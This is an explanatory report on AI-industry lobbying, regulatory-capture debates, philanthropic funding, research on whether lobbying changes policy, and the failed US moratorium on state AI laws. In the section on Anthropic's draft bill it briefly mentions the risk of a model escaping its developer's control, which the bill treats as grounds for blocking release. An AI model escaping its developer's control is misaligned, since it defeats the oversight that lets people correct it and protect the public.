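| Meta | Opposes review before release; offers access during training | Lobbied to block them in 2025 | Wants regulation at federal level | Unclear |
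| Nvidia | Unclear | Opposes state-by-state rules | Wants a single federal rule | Looser controls |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed regulating model development in 2025 | Argues that several are unconstitutional | Supported the 2025 moratorium | Unclear |

The companies come closest to agreeing on preemption. Even Anthropic would accept it on some terms, and the dispute is mainly about what Congress must pass first. In Axios' sponsored interview *Inside the AI race*, Meta's Joel Kaplan said it seemed "clear to us" that regulation should happen at the federal level. The companies disagree most about whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

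### Anthropic's draft bill

A company's public framework can also be stricter than the text it gives to legislators. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's narrow power to block models. It would apply only to a foreseeable, imminent danger from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the danger would have to be as large as the catastrophic risks that the state frontier laws define. The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

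The bill would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had called this danger "evaluator shopping" in June, and had suggested rating evaluators and assigning the best ones to developers at random.

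Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The court requirement was one of the options Anthropic had published in June, so the draft did not contradict the framework on every point. But Anthropic chose a lenient form of enforcement while asking Congress to override state laws. So not all of its lobbying counts as pressure for stricter rules, even though the company wants more regulation than most of its competitors do.

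### Are safety rules themselves a form of capture?

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and replied that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

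Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the post. The charge is that Anthropic frightens the government into passing rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which removes competition from startups and developers who publish their models openly. He also predicted that a federal regulator would create "long queues" of models awaiting approval, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). The DMV, the state office that licenses American drivers, is known for long waits.

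Amodei had replied to the original charge by pointing to SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption, and startups are among its most important customers. In August he added that the company tries to design proposals that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors.

The exemption is a good answer for most startups, but a weaker one for a company about to become a frontier developer. Khan compares audits and pre-release tests at that point to a "tollbooth." The burden depends on the rule. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an auditor, but waiting months for permission to release its main product could do real damage. Sacks's warning about queues therefore applies much more to a licensing system than to SB 53, or to OpenAI's plan, under which a late evaluation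 would not delay a release.

Kahn answers Sacks by noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite extensive food and labour rules. Large chains probably find it easier to comply, but competition survives and customers are safer. The comparison is imperfect because only a handful of companies build frontier models, so losing one potential competitor would matter far more than losing one restaurant.

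Some academic critics make almost the opposite complaint, that companies use safety to get weaker rules. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that technical practices such as model evaluations and alignment methods (ways of making a model behave as its developer intends) can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries that the "AI safety" label gives harmful systems a "veneer of safety". Dickinson, who distrusts regulation for other reasons, also notes that large technology companies often promote their own internal practices as the standard for everyone.

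The record of state legislation fits this complaint better than Sacks's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals failed while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. SB 53 requires safety frameworks like those several leading developers had already published voluntarily, so it required relatively little change from them. Legislators may also have copied existing practice because nobody had tested anything else, or because a modest bill was easier to pass.

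Control over the tests may matter more than the wording of a law. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would work with developers on its methods for measuring dangerous abilities. Khan argues that a neutral law would in effect be an industry regime if it relied on benchmarks written by the industry, and wants CAISI to keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders validate them. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* raises a related concern about Google's proposal, which reserves special oversight for national-security and public-safety risks and leaves other harms mostly to existing law.

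Warnings about regulatory capture can serve commercial interests too. An investor who wants no rules can sound like a defender of competition by describing any proposed rule as a gift to the largest companies. Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz deserve the same suspicion as Anthropic, since venture capitalists profit when their companies face fewer duties. One partial check is whether someone held a view before they could profit from it. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Sincere people can still write rules that suit their employers, so the terms of a proposal are better evidence than its author's motives. Compulsory outside evaluation and a power to block releases, for example, would burden Anthropic itself.

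### The philanthropic money behind safety advocacy

Much of the funding for AI safety groups comes from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it committed $55 million over five years to set up a centre on security and emerging technology at Georgetown University. In early 2025 it invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research. This money was mostly for research, so it is not comparable with what companies report spending on lobbying.

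Some smaller grants went to organisations that work closely with government. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million the year before for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December 2023, Politico also reported that the research institute RAND had helped draft Biden's AI order, including its reporting requirements for developers. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. So an organisation with private funding and a view on AI risk helped write the federal rule that Trump revoked in 2025.

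Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Brad Carson helped found before Public First, lobbies Congress for AI safeguards. Its donors can stay private, so a total based on published grants could miss much of its income.

Critics object that a few wealthy donors have gained unusual access to the officials who write AI policy. Some also argue that the money shifts attention from present harms such as discrimination to speculative catastrophes, and that the licensing rules some grantees favour would help the leading companies. The funders have ties to one of those companies, Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

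The ties are a conflict of interest, but they can't explain why Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, before Anthropic existed. The objection about access is stronger, because $3 million for staff in the right offices may achieve more than a much larger advertising campaign. That objection applies equally to the industry's lobbyists and to the executives on the White House's advisory council.

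### Why the total misleads

Adding all this money together would hide the disagreements. Campaign Legal Center counted over $180 million in AI-linked political donations. If that includes both of Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, $40 million, or up to 22% of the total, went to a group that wants stronger rules. Anthropic also spent more than OpenAI on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about 61% of their combined spending. On chip exports, a single total would combine Nvidia's spending with that of companies lobbying against Nvidia.

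One side's spending cannot simply be subtracted from the other's, because money spent on a policy paper does not offset money spent attacking a legislator. Anthropic's gifts exclude election campaigns, which are the main purpose of Leading the Future.

Anthropic made both gifts in 2026, after Trump had signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, whereas Leading the Future had been raising money since 2025. The industry's political donations were therefore more one-sided when Trump signed the order than the totals for the whole cycle suggest. Anyone who claims that the industry's money caused the retreat has to identify which company asked for a particular change and how much it had spent before officials made it.

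## How can money change AI policy, and how could anyone tell?

A company can ask for a policy, spend heavily on it and get it even though the money made no difference, because officials may have already wanted the same thing. Money can also change policy without changing anyone's mind, by helping sympathetic officials get more done. Political scientists and economists have studied both possibilities for decades, mostly in older fields such as energy, farming and trade. The few studies of AI describe how companies try to influence policy but do not measure how often the companies succeed.

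### The routes from spending to policy

The crudest way for money to change policy is to trade donations for votes, but the evidence that this happens is weak. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, cite a careful study of farm groups that timed their donations around votes on two farm bills. The study implied that the groups won votes by giving just $180 more during the debate on one bill and $130 more during the other. If votes could be bought for so little, almost anyone could buy one, so the donations probably explain little. Serlin and You (2026), who study trade policy, also find a direct exchange hard to reconcile with the evidence on how lobbying works.

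Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if their job were to buy or change votes. Hall and Deardorff explain this by treating lobbying as a "legislative subsidy". A legislator cares about more causes than she has the time and staff to pursue. A lobbyist offers her free research, political intelligence and labour on one of them, such as help drafting a bill, and she gets further with it than she would have alone. She still pursues her own goals, but the lobbyist has affected which ones get her attention.

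*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) quotes a lobbyist whose group had sorted the 435 members of the House into 131 firm supporters, 223 firm opponents and 81 in between. The group gave its counts to the whips, who organise each party's votes, and its allies in Congress then tried to persuade their colleagues. A voting record would show little of this help, because legislators who have always disliked regulation would vote the same way without it. But without the help, they might not have had a finished bill to vote on.

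The theory applies to every side of the AI debate. The philanthropic grants that placed technology specialists in congressional offices were a subsidy too.

Donations can also buy access. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members. Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only some of the offices, chosen at random. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the attendees were donors. Because the choice was random, the difference can't be due to donors being better connected or more persistent than other people. The experiment didn't measure whether the meetings changed any policy.

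Companies can also gain access by hiring people from government. One expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The prospect of such a job might also influence officials still in government. Another expert expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules, because of that person's contacts.

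Agenda-setting works earlier in the process, by influencing which problems officials think they have to solve. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach describes how their accounts of AI's past and future made some kinds of regulation seem natural and others unworkable or even un-American. The study analysed only themes in the testimony, so it can't show that senators would have written different bills after hearing other witnesses.

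The last route is the threat of spending against a politician at the next election. In 2023, well before it helped fund Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. The announcement cost almost nothing, but one of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study reported that many elected officials took it to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

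How much politicians should fear such a threat depends partly on whether campaigns persuade voters. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, and estimated that contact from campaigns had zero effect, on average, on which candidate people chose in general elections. Most of the experiments tested canvassing, calls and mail, so they are weaker evidence about television advertising. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries, where voters can't rely on party to choose a candidate, and AI super PACs spent most of their money on primaries. But as with Fairshake, a threat can influence politicians who believe the spending sways voters, even if it doesn't.

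### Power that needs no lobbyist

All these routes are forms of instrumental power, the influence that business gains through actions such as lobbying, donating or campaigning. Business also has structural power, which requires no action because governments depend on its investment, jobs or technology. For example, a finance minister may leave a large employer alone without ever hearing from its lobbyists.

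Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, discusses research on Ireland and Hungary, which both built their growth on foreign investment. Ireland depends on American technology companies and Hungary on German carmakers, and each country's understanding with those companies survived financial crises and changes of government. But Hungary's government also imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks, which mattered less to its plans for growth. Structural power therefore belongs to particular companies at particular times. Companies also depend on governments, as the technology companies in Ireland came to rely on the Irish government to defend their interests in the European Union.

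AI companies plausibly have this kind of power. Their data centres account for a large share of recent business investment in the United States, and the armed forces want their models. An official who fears losing the investment or the models might avoid regulating the companies even if they spent nothing on politics.

Officials may favour the AI industry because they depend on it for investment and military technology (its structural power), or because it lobbies them and spends money on politics (its instrumental power). The data centres and the military's interest in AI would exist without the spending, so a policy that officials adopted only because of that dependence would have happened anyway and is not evidence that lobbying works. In practice the two kinds of power often overlap, as when a company's lobbyists warn officials that a rule will drive investment abroad.

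### Quiet and noisy issues

Business influence varies by issue. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the rules for corporate takeovers in several European countries and Japan. These rules matter enormously to managers, but few voters follow them. Culpepper argues that managers got their way because they were better able to lobby and legislators deferred to them, and that campaign donations mattered much less. The book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), summarizes the main claim: "business power goes down as political salience goes up," where salience means how much the public cares about an issue.

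Voters can pay attention to only a few issues at a time. On other issues, politicians have little to fear from siding with business and often need its expertise. Once the media cover an issue and voters start to care, siding with an unpopular company becomes risky.

The US Chamber of Commerce is one of the biggest spenders on lobbying. But according to American Affairs, the political scientist Mark Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the Chamber had taken a position and found that it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The issues that unite business are often ones that voters notice. When companies disagree, governments can play them off against each other, as the British government did with the country's large banks after the financial crisis.

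If Culpepper is right, AI companies should do worst on prominent issues like data centres and best on details such as which models a testing rule covers or who audits the tests. Large super PACs fit the theory less well, because they draw attention to issues on which companies benefit from public inattention. The attacks on Alex Bores, for example, brought national attention to a state law that few people had heard of. An accident or a campaign by opponents can also make an issue prominent, so a company that wins while the public isn't paying attention may later have to fight over the same rule in public.

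### Does the side with more money win?

Baumgartner and colleagues ran one of the largest studies of this question. To avoid relying on famous scandals, they took a random sample of organisations from federal lobbying reports, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

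Baumgartner and colleagues found that 60% of the lobbying campaigns they studied failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns. One of the best predictors of success was defending the existing policy.

Money could still affect policy despite this. Wealthy groups may have won the earlier fights that shaped existing policy, and now they only have to defend it. Both sides often have money, which can hide the effect of each side's spending. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that total spending may cancel out while the positions of a few entrenched groups at the top still affect which policies pass. About 40% of the advocates in the 98 cases were government officials, so counting only lobbyists' money leaves out many of the most important people.

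Existing policy is easier to keep than to change. This helps AI companies that want to stop a new state bill, but hinders those that want Congress to override state laws, because Congress would have to pass a new law. The same budget should therefore achieve more when spent on stopping a state bill.

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated the effect of money more directly. Kang tracked 538 energy policies that were before Congress in 2007 and 2008, even when legislators moved them to other bills. A solar tax credit, for example, failed as part of an energy bill but later became law in the bank bailout. Congress enacted 45 of the policies. Energy companies and their associations spent about $608 million on lobbying over the same two years.

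Lobbying reports do not break down spending by policy, so Kang estimated the breakdown using a mathematical model of competing groups. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. A single group with no competitors would have needed to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 points. Opposing lobbies cancelled out about a fifth of the direct effects, so competition alone does not explain why the total effect was so small.

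Yet the average return on this spending was between 137% and 152%, because a policy was worth over $500 million on average to the group that wanted it. Raising the chance of gaining $500 million by 1.2 percentage points is worth $6 million, twice the $3 million it would cost. Lobbying can therefore be an excellent investment for a company even if it rarely decides the outcome.

These estimates leave out some of the routes to influence that matter most for AI. Kang covers policies that legislators had already introduced, and acknowledges in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* that political activity might also keep policies off the agenda. Kang also models environmental groups as minor players, but AI safety groups have been too prominent for a study of AI policy to treat them the same way.

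### Why do companies spend so little?

Companies spend far less on politics than one would expect if policy is worth so much to them. The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder examined this puzzle in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Campaign spending in the 2000 elections was about $3 billion, while the federal government spent about $1.8 trillion that year. They argued that most donors were individuals who gave because they cared about politics, not because they expected a return. Hall and Deardorff add that the typical donation from an interest group's political committee was well under $1,000, far below the legal limit.

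One explanation is that extra money quickly stops being useful. Legislators have limited time, so a tenth lobbyist may add little to the work of the first nine. Kang's model assumes that each group keeps spending until another dollar would only just pay for itself, so a high average return doesn't mean doubling the budget would double the gain. Companies may also hold back because their competitors would share the benefits of a weaker rule, or because structural power already gives them much of what they want.

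The puzzle makes it risky to judge influence by the size of a budget. Meta spends far less on lobbying than on data centres, which might mean that it needs little help from Congress, that more lobbying would achieve nothing, or that a little lobbying is enough. Findings about small donations may not apply to the super PACs, because Leading the Future's largest donations were thousands of times bigger than those in most of the older research.

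### What counts as capture?

Many arguments about AI money are accusations of regulatory capture. In the classic account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example through licences that keep competitors out. David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic follows this model. Later scholars also applied the term to cases in which an industry weakens or removes rules. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this corrosive capture, and it is much closer to what critics of the regulatory retreat allege.

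Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture should first say what policy would serve the public interest, specifically enough for others to dispute it. They should then show that actual policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry meant to cause the move and acted in a way that could plausibly have done so. A company getting a policy it likes is not enough to prove capture, because the policy may be good for the public or may have had other causes.

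People disagree most about the public interest. Wei and colleagues asked their experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals, including preventing harm, encouraging innovation and protecting privacy. Someone who puts innovation first could see the end of Biden's reporting rule as a return to the public interest, even if lobbyists had written the order that ended it. But people can investigate how far spending caused a policy without agreeing on whether the policy was good.

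### What studies of AI have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In each interview, they presented a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Route | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
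|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, for example by withholding it | 9 |
| Officials' regard for industry's expertise and social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

The experts worried mainly that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost already keeps most competitors out. The low score for information overload fits a later finding by Tran and colleagues that businesses cite relatively little evidence in public comments.

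The table counts opinions, so it does not show that agenda-setting has four times the effect of donations. The sample was small and not random. The interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed, and one expert who did not yet consider donations a dominant route expected them to become important. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, but they were interviewed while Biden's order was still in force and before the retreat began. Their view is therefore a baseline and can't show what happened afterwards.

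The emphasis on agenda-setting is compatible with Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the terms of debate changed on only four of their 98 issues. They mostly studied attempts to reframe well-established issues, and their method could not show how the original framing had come about. In early 2024, Congress was still deciding what kind of problem AI was. Companies may have had an unusually good chance to influence how AI was first framed, and their opponents may now find that framing hard to change.

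In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in news coverage. They defined 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings, sponsoring research and exaggerating what a technology can do, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. The most common accompanying argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

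These counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Seventy-five came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. The other 25 came from a collection of articles about capture that experts had compiled. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles in the experts' collection but 3% of the Reuters ones. The mechanisms were also hard to identify consistently. Two people labelled each article separately. Before they discussed their disagreements, their labels matched exactly for 21 of the 100 articles and had nothing in common for 35.

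A larger problem is that the list includes mechanisms that would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. One is a government "adopting industry framing", but a minister who says that regulation hurts innovation may have believed it for years. Another is ignoring copyright law, which a company can do without influencing any official. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their list is useful for deciding where to look for influence, but it does not show that industry changed policy in each of the 249 instances.

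### Measuring the share that money caused

A simple formula makes the causal question more precise. Let p1 be the probability of an outcome, such as the repeal of a rule, with the industry's spending, and let p0 be its probability without the spending but with everything else the same. The share of the outcome attributable to the spending is then:

(p1 − p0) / p1

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 identical legislatures each had a 60% chance of dropping an AI bill with industry spending and a 45% chance without it. About 60 would drop the bill with the spending, compared with about 45 without it. The spending would therefore have caused about 15 of the 60 decisions to drop the bill, or a quarter, assuming it never saved a bill that would otherwise have been dropped.

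The same 15-point effect can be a small or a large share, depending on how likely the outcome was anyway. These cases are invented too:

| Chance with spending (p1) | Chance without spending (p0) | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 16% |
| 60% | 45% | 25% |
| 20% | 5% | 75% |

Money's share of the credit is therefore larger when it helps produce an unlikely result than when it supports one that was already likely. The share is negative if the spending made the result less likely, as might happen if voters punished a candidate for accepting the industry's support.

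Economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode have estimated such an effect for a real bill, the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a major climate bill that Congress considered in 2009 but that never became law. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that companies that expected to lose money from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, which raised its chance of failure by the same amount. Since the chance of failure can't be more than 100%, their estimate implies that lobbying accounted for at least 13% of the failure.

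No one can observe p0, the probability of an AI policy outcome without the spending, yet the share of the outcome attributed to the spending depends heavily on it. If p1, the probability with the spending, is 60%, a p0 of 55% gives a share of 8%, while a p0 of 30% gives 50%. The share also depends on whose spending is removed. Removing all AI companies' spending would remove Anthropic's support for stronger rules along with Leading the Future's opposition to them.

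The shares for different causes do not have to add up to 100%. A rule might fall only if a new president dislikes it and the industry also campaigns against it. Removing either cause would then save the rule, so the formula would assign 100% of the outcome to each. Evidence that a change of government was essential therefore does not prove that lobbying was irrelevant.

### Four tests for a causal claim

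Timing is the easiest test, because spending can't cause a decision that came before it. But earlier spending is not necessarily a cause, since companies hire more lobbyists when they expect a policy fight. Timing is stronger evidence if officials had publicly planned something else and changed course soon after the spending began, with no election or other major event in between.

Comparing places or issues can help rule out other causes. If money matters, policy should move further towards the industry where it spends more. But companies spend most where they face the strictest bills, which can make lobbying look useless or even counterproductive. The best comparisons keep the politics as similar as possible, for example by looking at two AI bills in the same legislature that attracted very different amounts of money or public attention.

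*The Market for Political Influence* gives an example of a good comparison. It finds that former officials who become lobbyists earn more than other lobbyists, but that this premium disappears when the politicians they know leave office. Their expertise has not changed, so clients must have been paying for the connection.

Documents such as drafts, emails and meeting records can show how an idea reached the people who made a decision. The best evidence would be versions of an official's plan from before and after a meeting with a company. Shared wording is weaker evidence, because the theory of legislative subsidy predicts that legislators will borrow text even from lobbyists they already agree with. A copied paragraph may show only that the lobbyist saved someone some work. Missing documents also prove little, since the public rarely sees records of private meetings.

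Any account of how money influences policy should also explain the cases where well-funded lobbying failed. Baumgartner and colleagues describe how telephone companies and nearly 100 allied groups tried in 2000 to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. The campaign had prominent lobbyists, a popular cause and no organised opponents. The House voted for repeal with only two members against, but the Senate ran out of time, and the proposal died after the federal budget surplus disappeared. Baumgartner and colleagues also describe how banks repeatedly failed to stop the growth of credit unions, small non-profit lenders with a friendly public image and a sympathetic regulator.

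Losses have to be defined carefully, because a lobby can lose a vote and still get part of what it wanted. Kang gives the example of a group that asks for a three-year extension of a tax credit and gets one year. Companies can also partly succeed when a rule they oppose becomes law in a weaker form, as New York's RAISE Act did.

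## Did the industry get the ban on state AI laws that it wanted?

The AI industry's most sustained demand in Washington has been that Congress stop states from regulating AI, and Congress has not done so. The Senate rejected the idea in July 2025, and party leaders left it out of the defence bill that December. The sponsors of the main House bill have since retreated so far that one now wants to protect stricter state laws. President Trump's executive order gave the industry part of what it wanted, but by late November 2026 the order had not led to a court ruling against any state AI law.

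### The ten-year moratorium

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a pause on state AI laws in 2024. In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote a ten-year version into the budget bill that carried most of Trump's domestic programme. The pause would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have enforced laws that treat AI like any other technology, such as a general ban on fraud. The committee proposed no federal AI rules to replace the state ones.

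OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the moratorium, and Anthropic opposed it. Google and Meta also lobbied that year to block state AI laws. If the moratorium had passed, California and New York would have had to wait until 2035 to enforce the frontier AI laws they enacted later that year.

The budget bill was a useful place to put the moratorium because such bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so Republicans did not need Democratic votes. Members also had to vote on the whole package, including the tax cuts. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had.

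Senate rules keep provisions with no real effect on the federal budget out of these bills. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new infrastructure money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

By then the opposition was broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the moratorium in May, and 17 Republican governors did the same in late June. Child-safety groups feared that it would stop states from acting on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Populist Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon saw it as a favour to technology companies they already distrusted. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee also had a local reason to object, because her state had passed a law in 2024 protecting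 musicians from AI copies of their voices.

On 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban from ten years to five and to exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. But a law would lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Opponents pointed out that a company could use those words in court against almost any of the laws the compromise was supposed to protect.

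Blackburn withdrew her support the next day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to delete the moratorium. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

The vote count exaggerates how badly the industry lost. Opponents needed 51 votes, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted together, they needed four Republicans. Once they clearly had those four, the other Republicans had nothing to gain by voting for an unpopular provision that was going to lose. A day earlier, the compromise still looked like it might pass.

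### The defence bill

House Republican leaders tried again that autumn. By 17 November they were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, according to Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes preemption. Congress passes this defence policy bill every year, so members often attach proposals that would struggle to pass on their own. On 18 November Trump backed the effort, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

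Supporters of preemption were better equipped than in the summer. CCIA published its estimate that it would save the government $600 billion, and Leading the Future had been raising money for three months. The new wording would again have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

The coalition that had defeated the moratorium responded quickly. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said in the group's *ALERT* (2025) that "nothing has fundamentally changed" since the 99 to 1 vote. On 26 November, a group of House members wrote to the leaders of both parties in both chambers to oppose any moratorium in the defence bill (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025).

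The defence bill also needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held only 53 seats. Any version of preemption therefore had to win Democratic votes, and this one offered Democrats little. In early December the leaders left preemption out of the bill. Members never voted on the proposal, so it is unclear how many would have supported it, but the threat of a $100 million election fund was not enough to get it included.

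### Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, days after the attempt in Congress failed. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and money.

The attorney general set up the litigation task force on 9 January 2026 in a memo to Justice Department staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. It includes lawyers from the department's Civil Division and the office that argues before the Supreme Court, and it consults Trump's advisers about which laws to challenge.

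JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating the task force didn't change anyone's legal duties. The Commerce Department first has to identify a state law and refer it to the Justice Department, which then has to sue and get a judge to block the law. Until then, companies must keep obeying it.

The first of those steps, a Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws, was due by 11 March 2026 but had still not been published when Cooper and colleagues later wrote about the Colorado lawsuit. According to S&P Global, Representatives Evans and Langworthy asked in a letter for the list to include New York's RAISE Act, arguing that the law made the state a "de facto national regulator".

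The funding condition uses a $42.45 billion federal programme for building broadband networks. About $21 billion of that was left for other uses, and states with "onerous" AI laws would not be eligible for their share. Cruz's version of the moratorium was similar, except that Congress would have set the condition itself.

The administration had trouble deciding how to apply this condition too. Officials had promised guidance by 11 March but postponed it to read the many comments they had received, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators it would be ready within two months. It had not appeared by late June, as Community Networks reported in *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’* (2026).

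There is little sign that the threat of losing money stopped states from legislating. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. The threat was vague, which might deter more legislators than a precise threat would, because any state could fear losing its money. Fierce Network reported one analyst's prediction that states would press Washington to define "onerous".

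On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### Colorado and Connecticut

Colorado's AI Act was the only state law that Order 14365 mentioned by name, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) points out. The 2024 act required disclosures and steps to prevent discrimination from companies that develop or use AI for decisions about matters such as mortgages, university admissions and jobs. A small firm selling hiring software could fall under it, so it was not frontier regulation.

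xAI sued to stop the act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. This appears to be the first time since the order that the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). It is unclear whether the task force was responsible. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) quoted the heads of its Civil Division, which belongs to the task force, and its Civil Rights Division, which the January memo does not list. The announcement did not mention the task force.

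Governor Jared Polis signed the weaker, notice-based replacement on 14 May, 20 days after the department asked to join the case and before any court had ruled on the two complaints. The new law drops compulsory bias audits and moves the start date from 30 June 2026 to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). EPIC objected that it also removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

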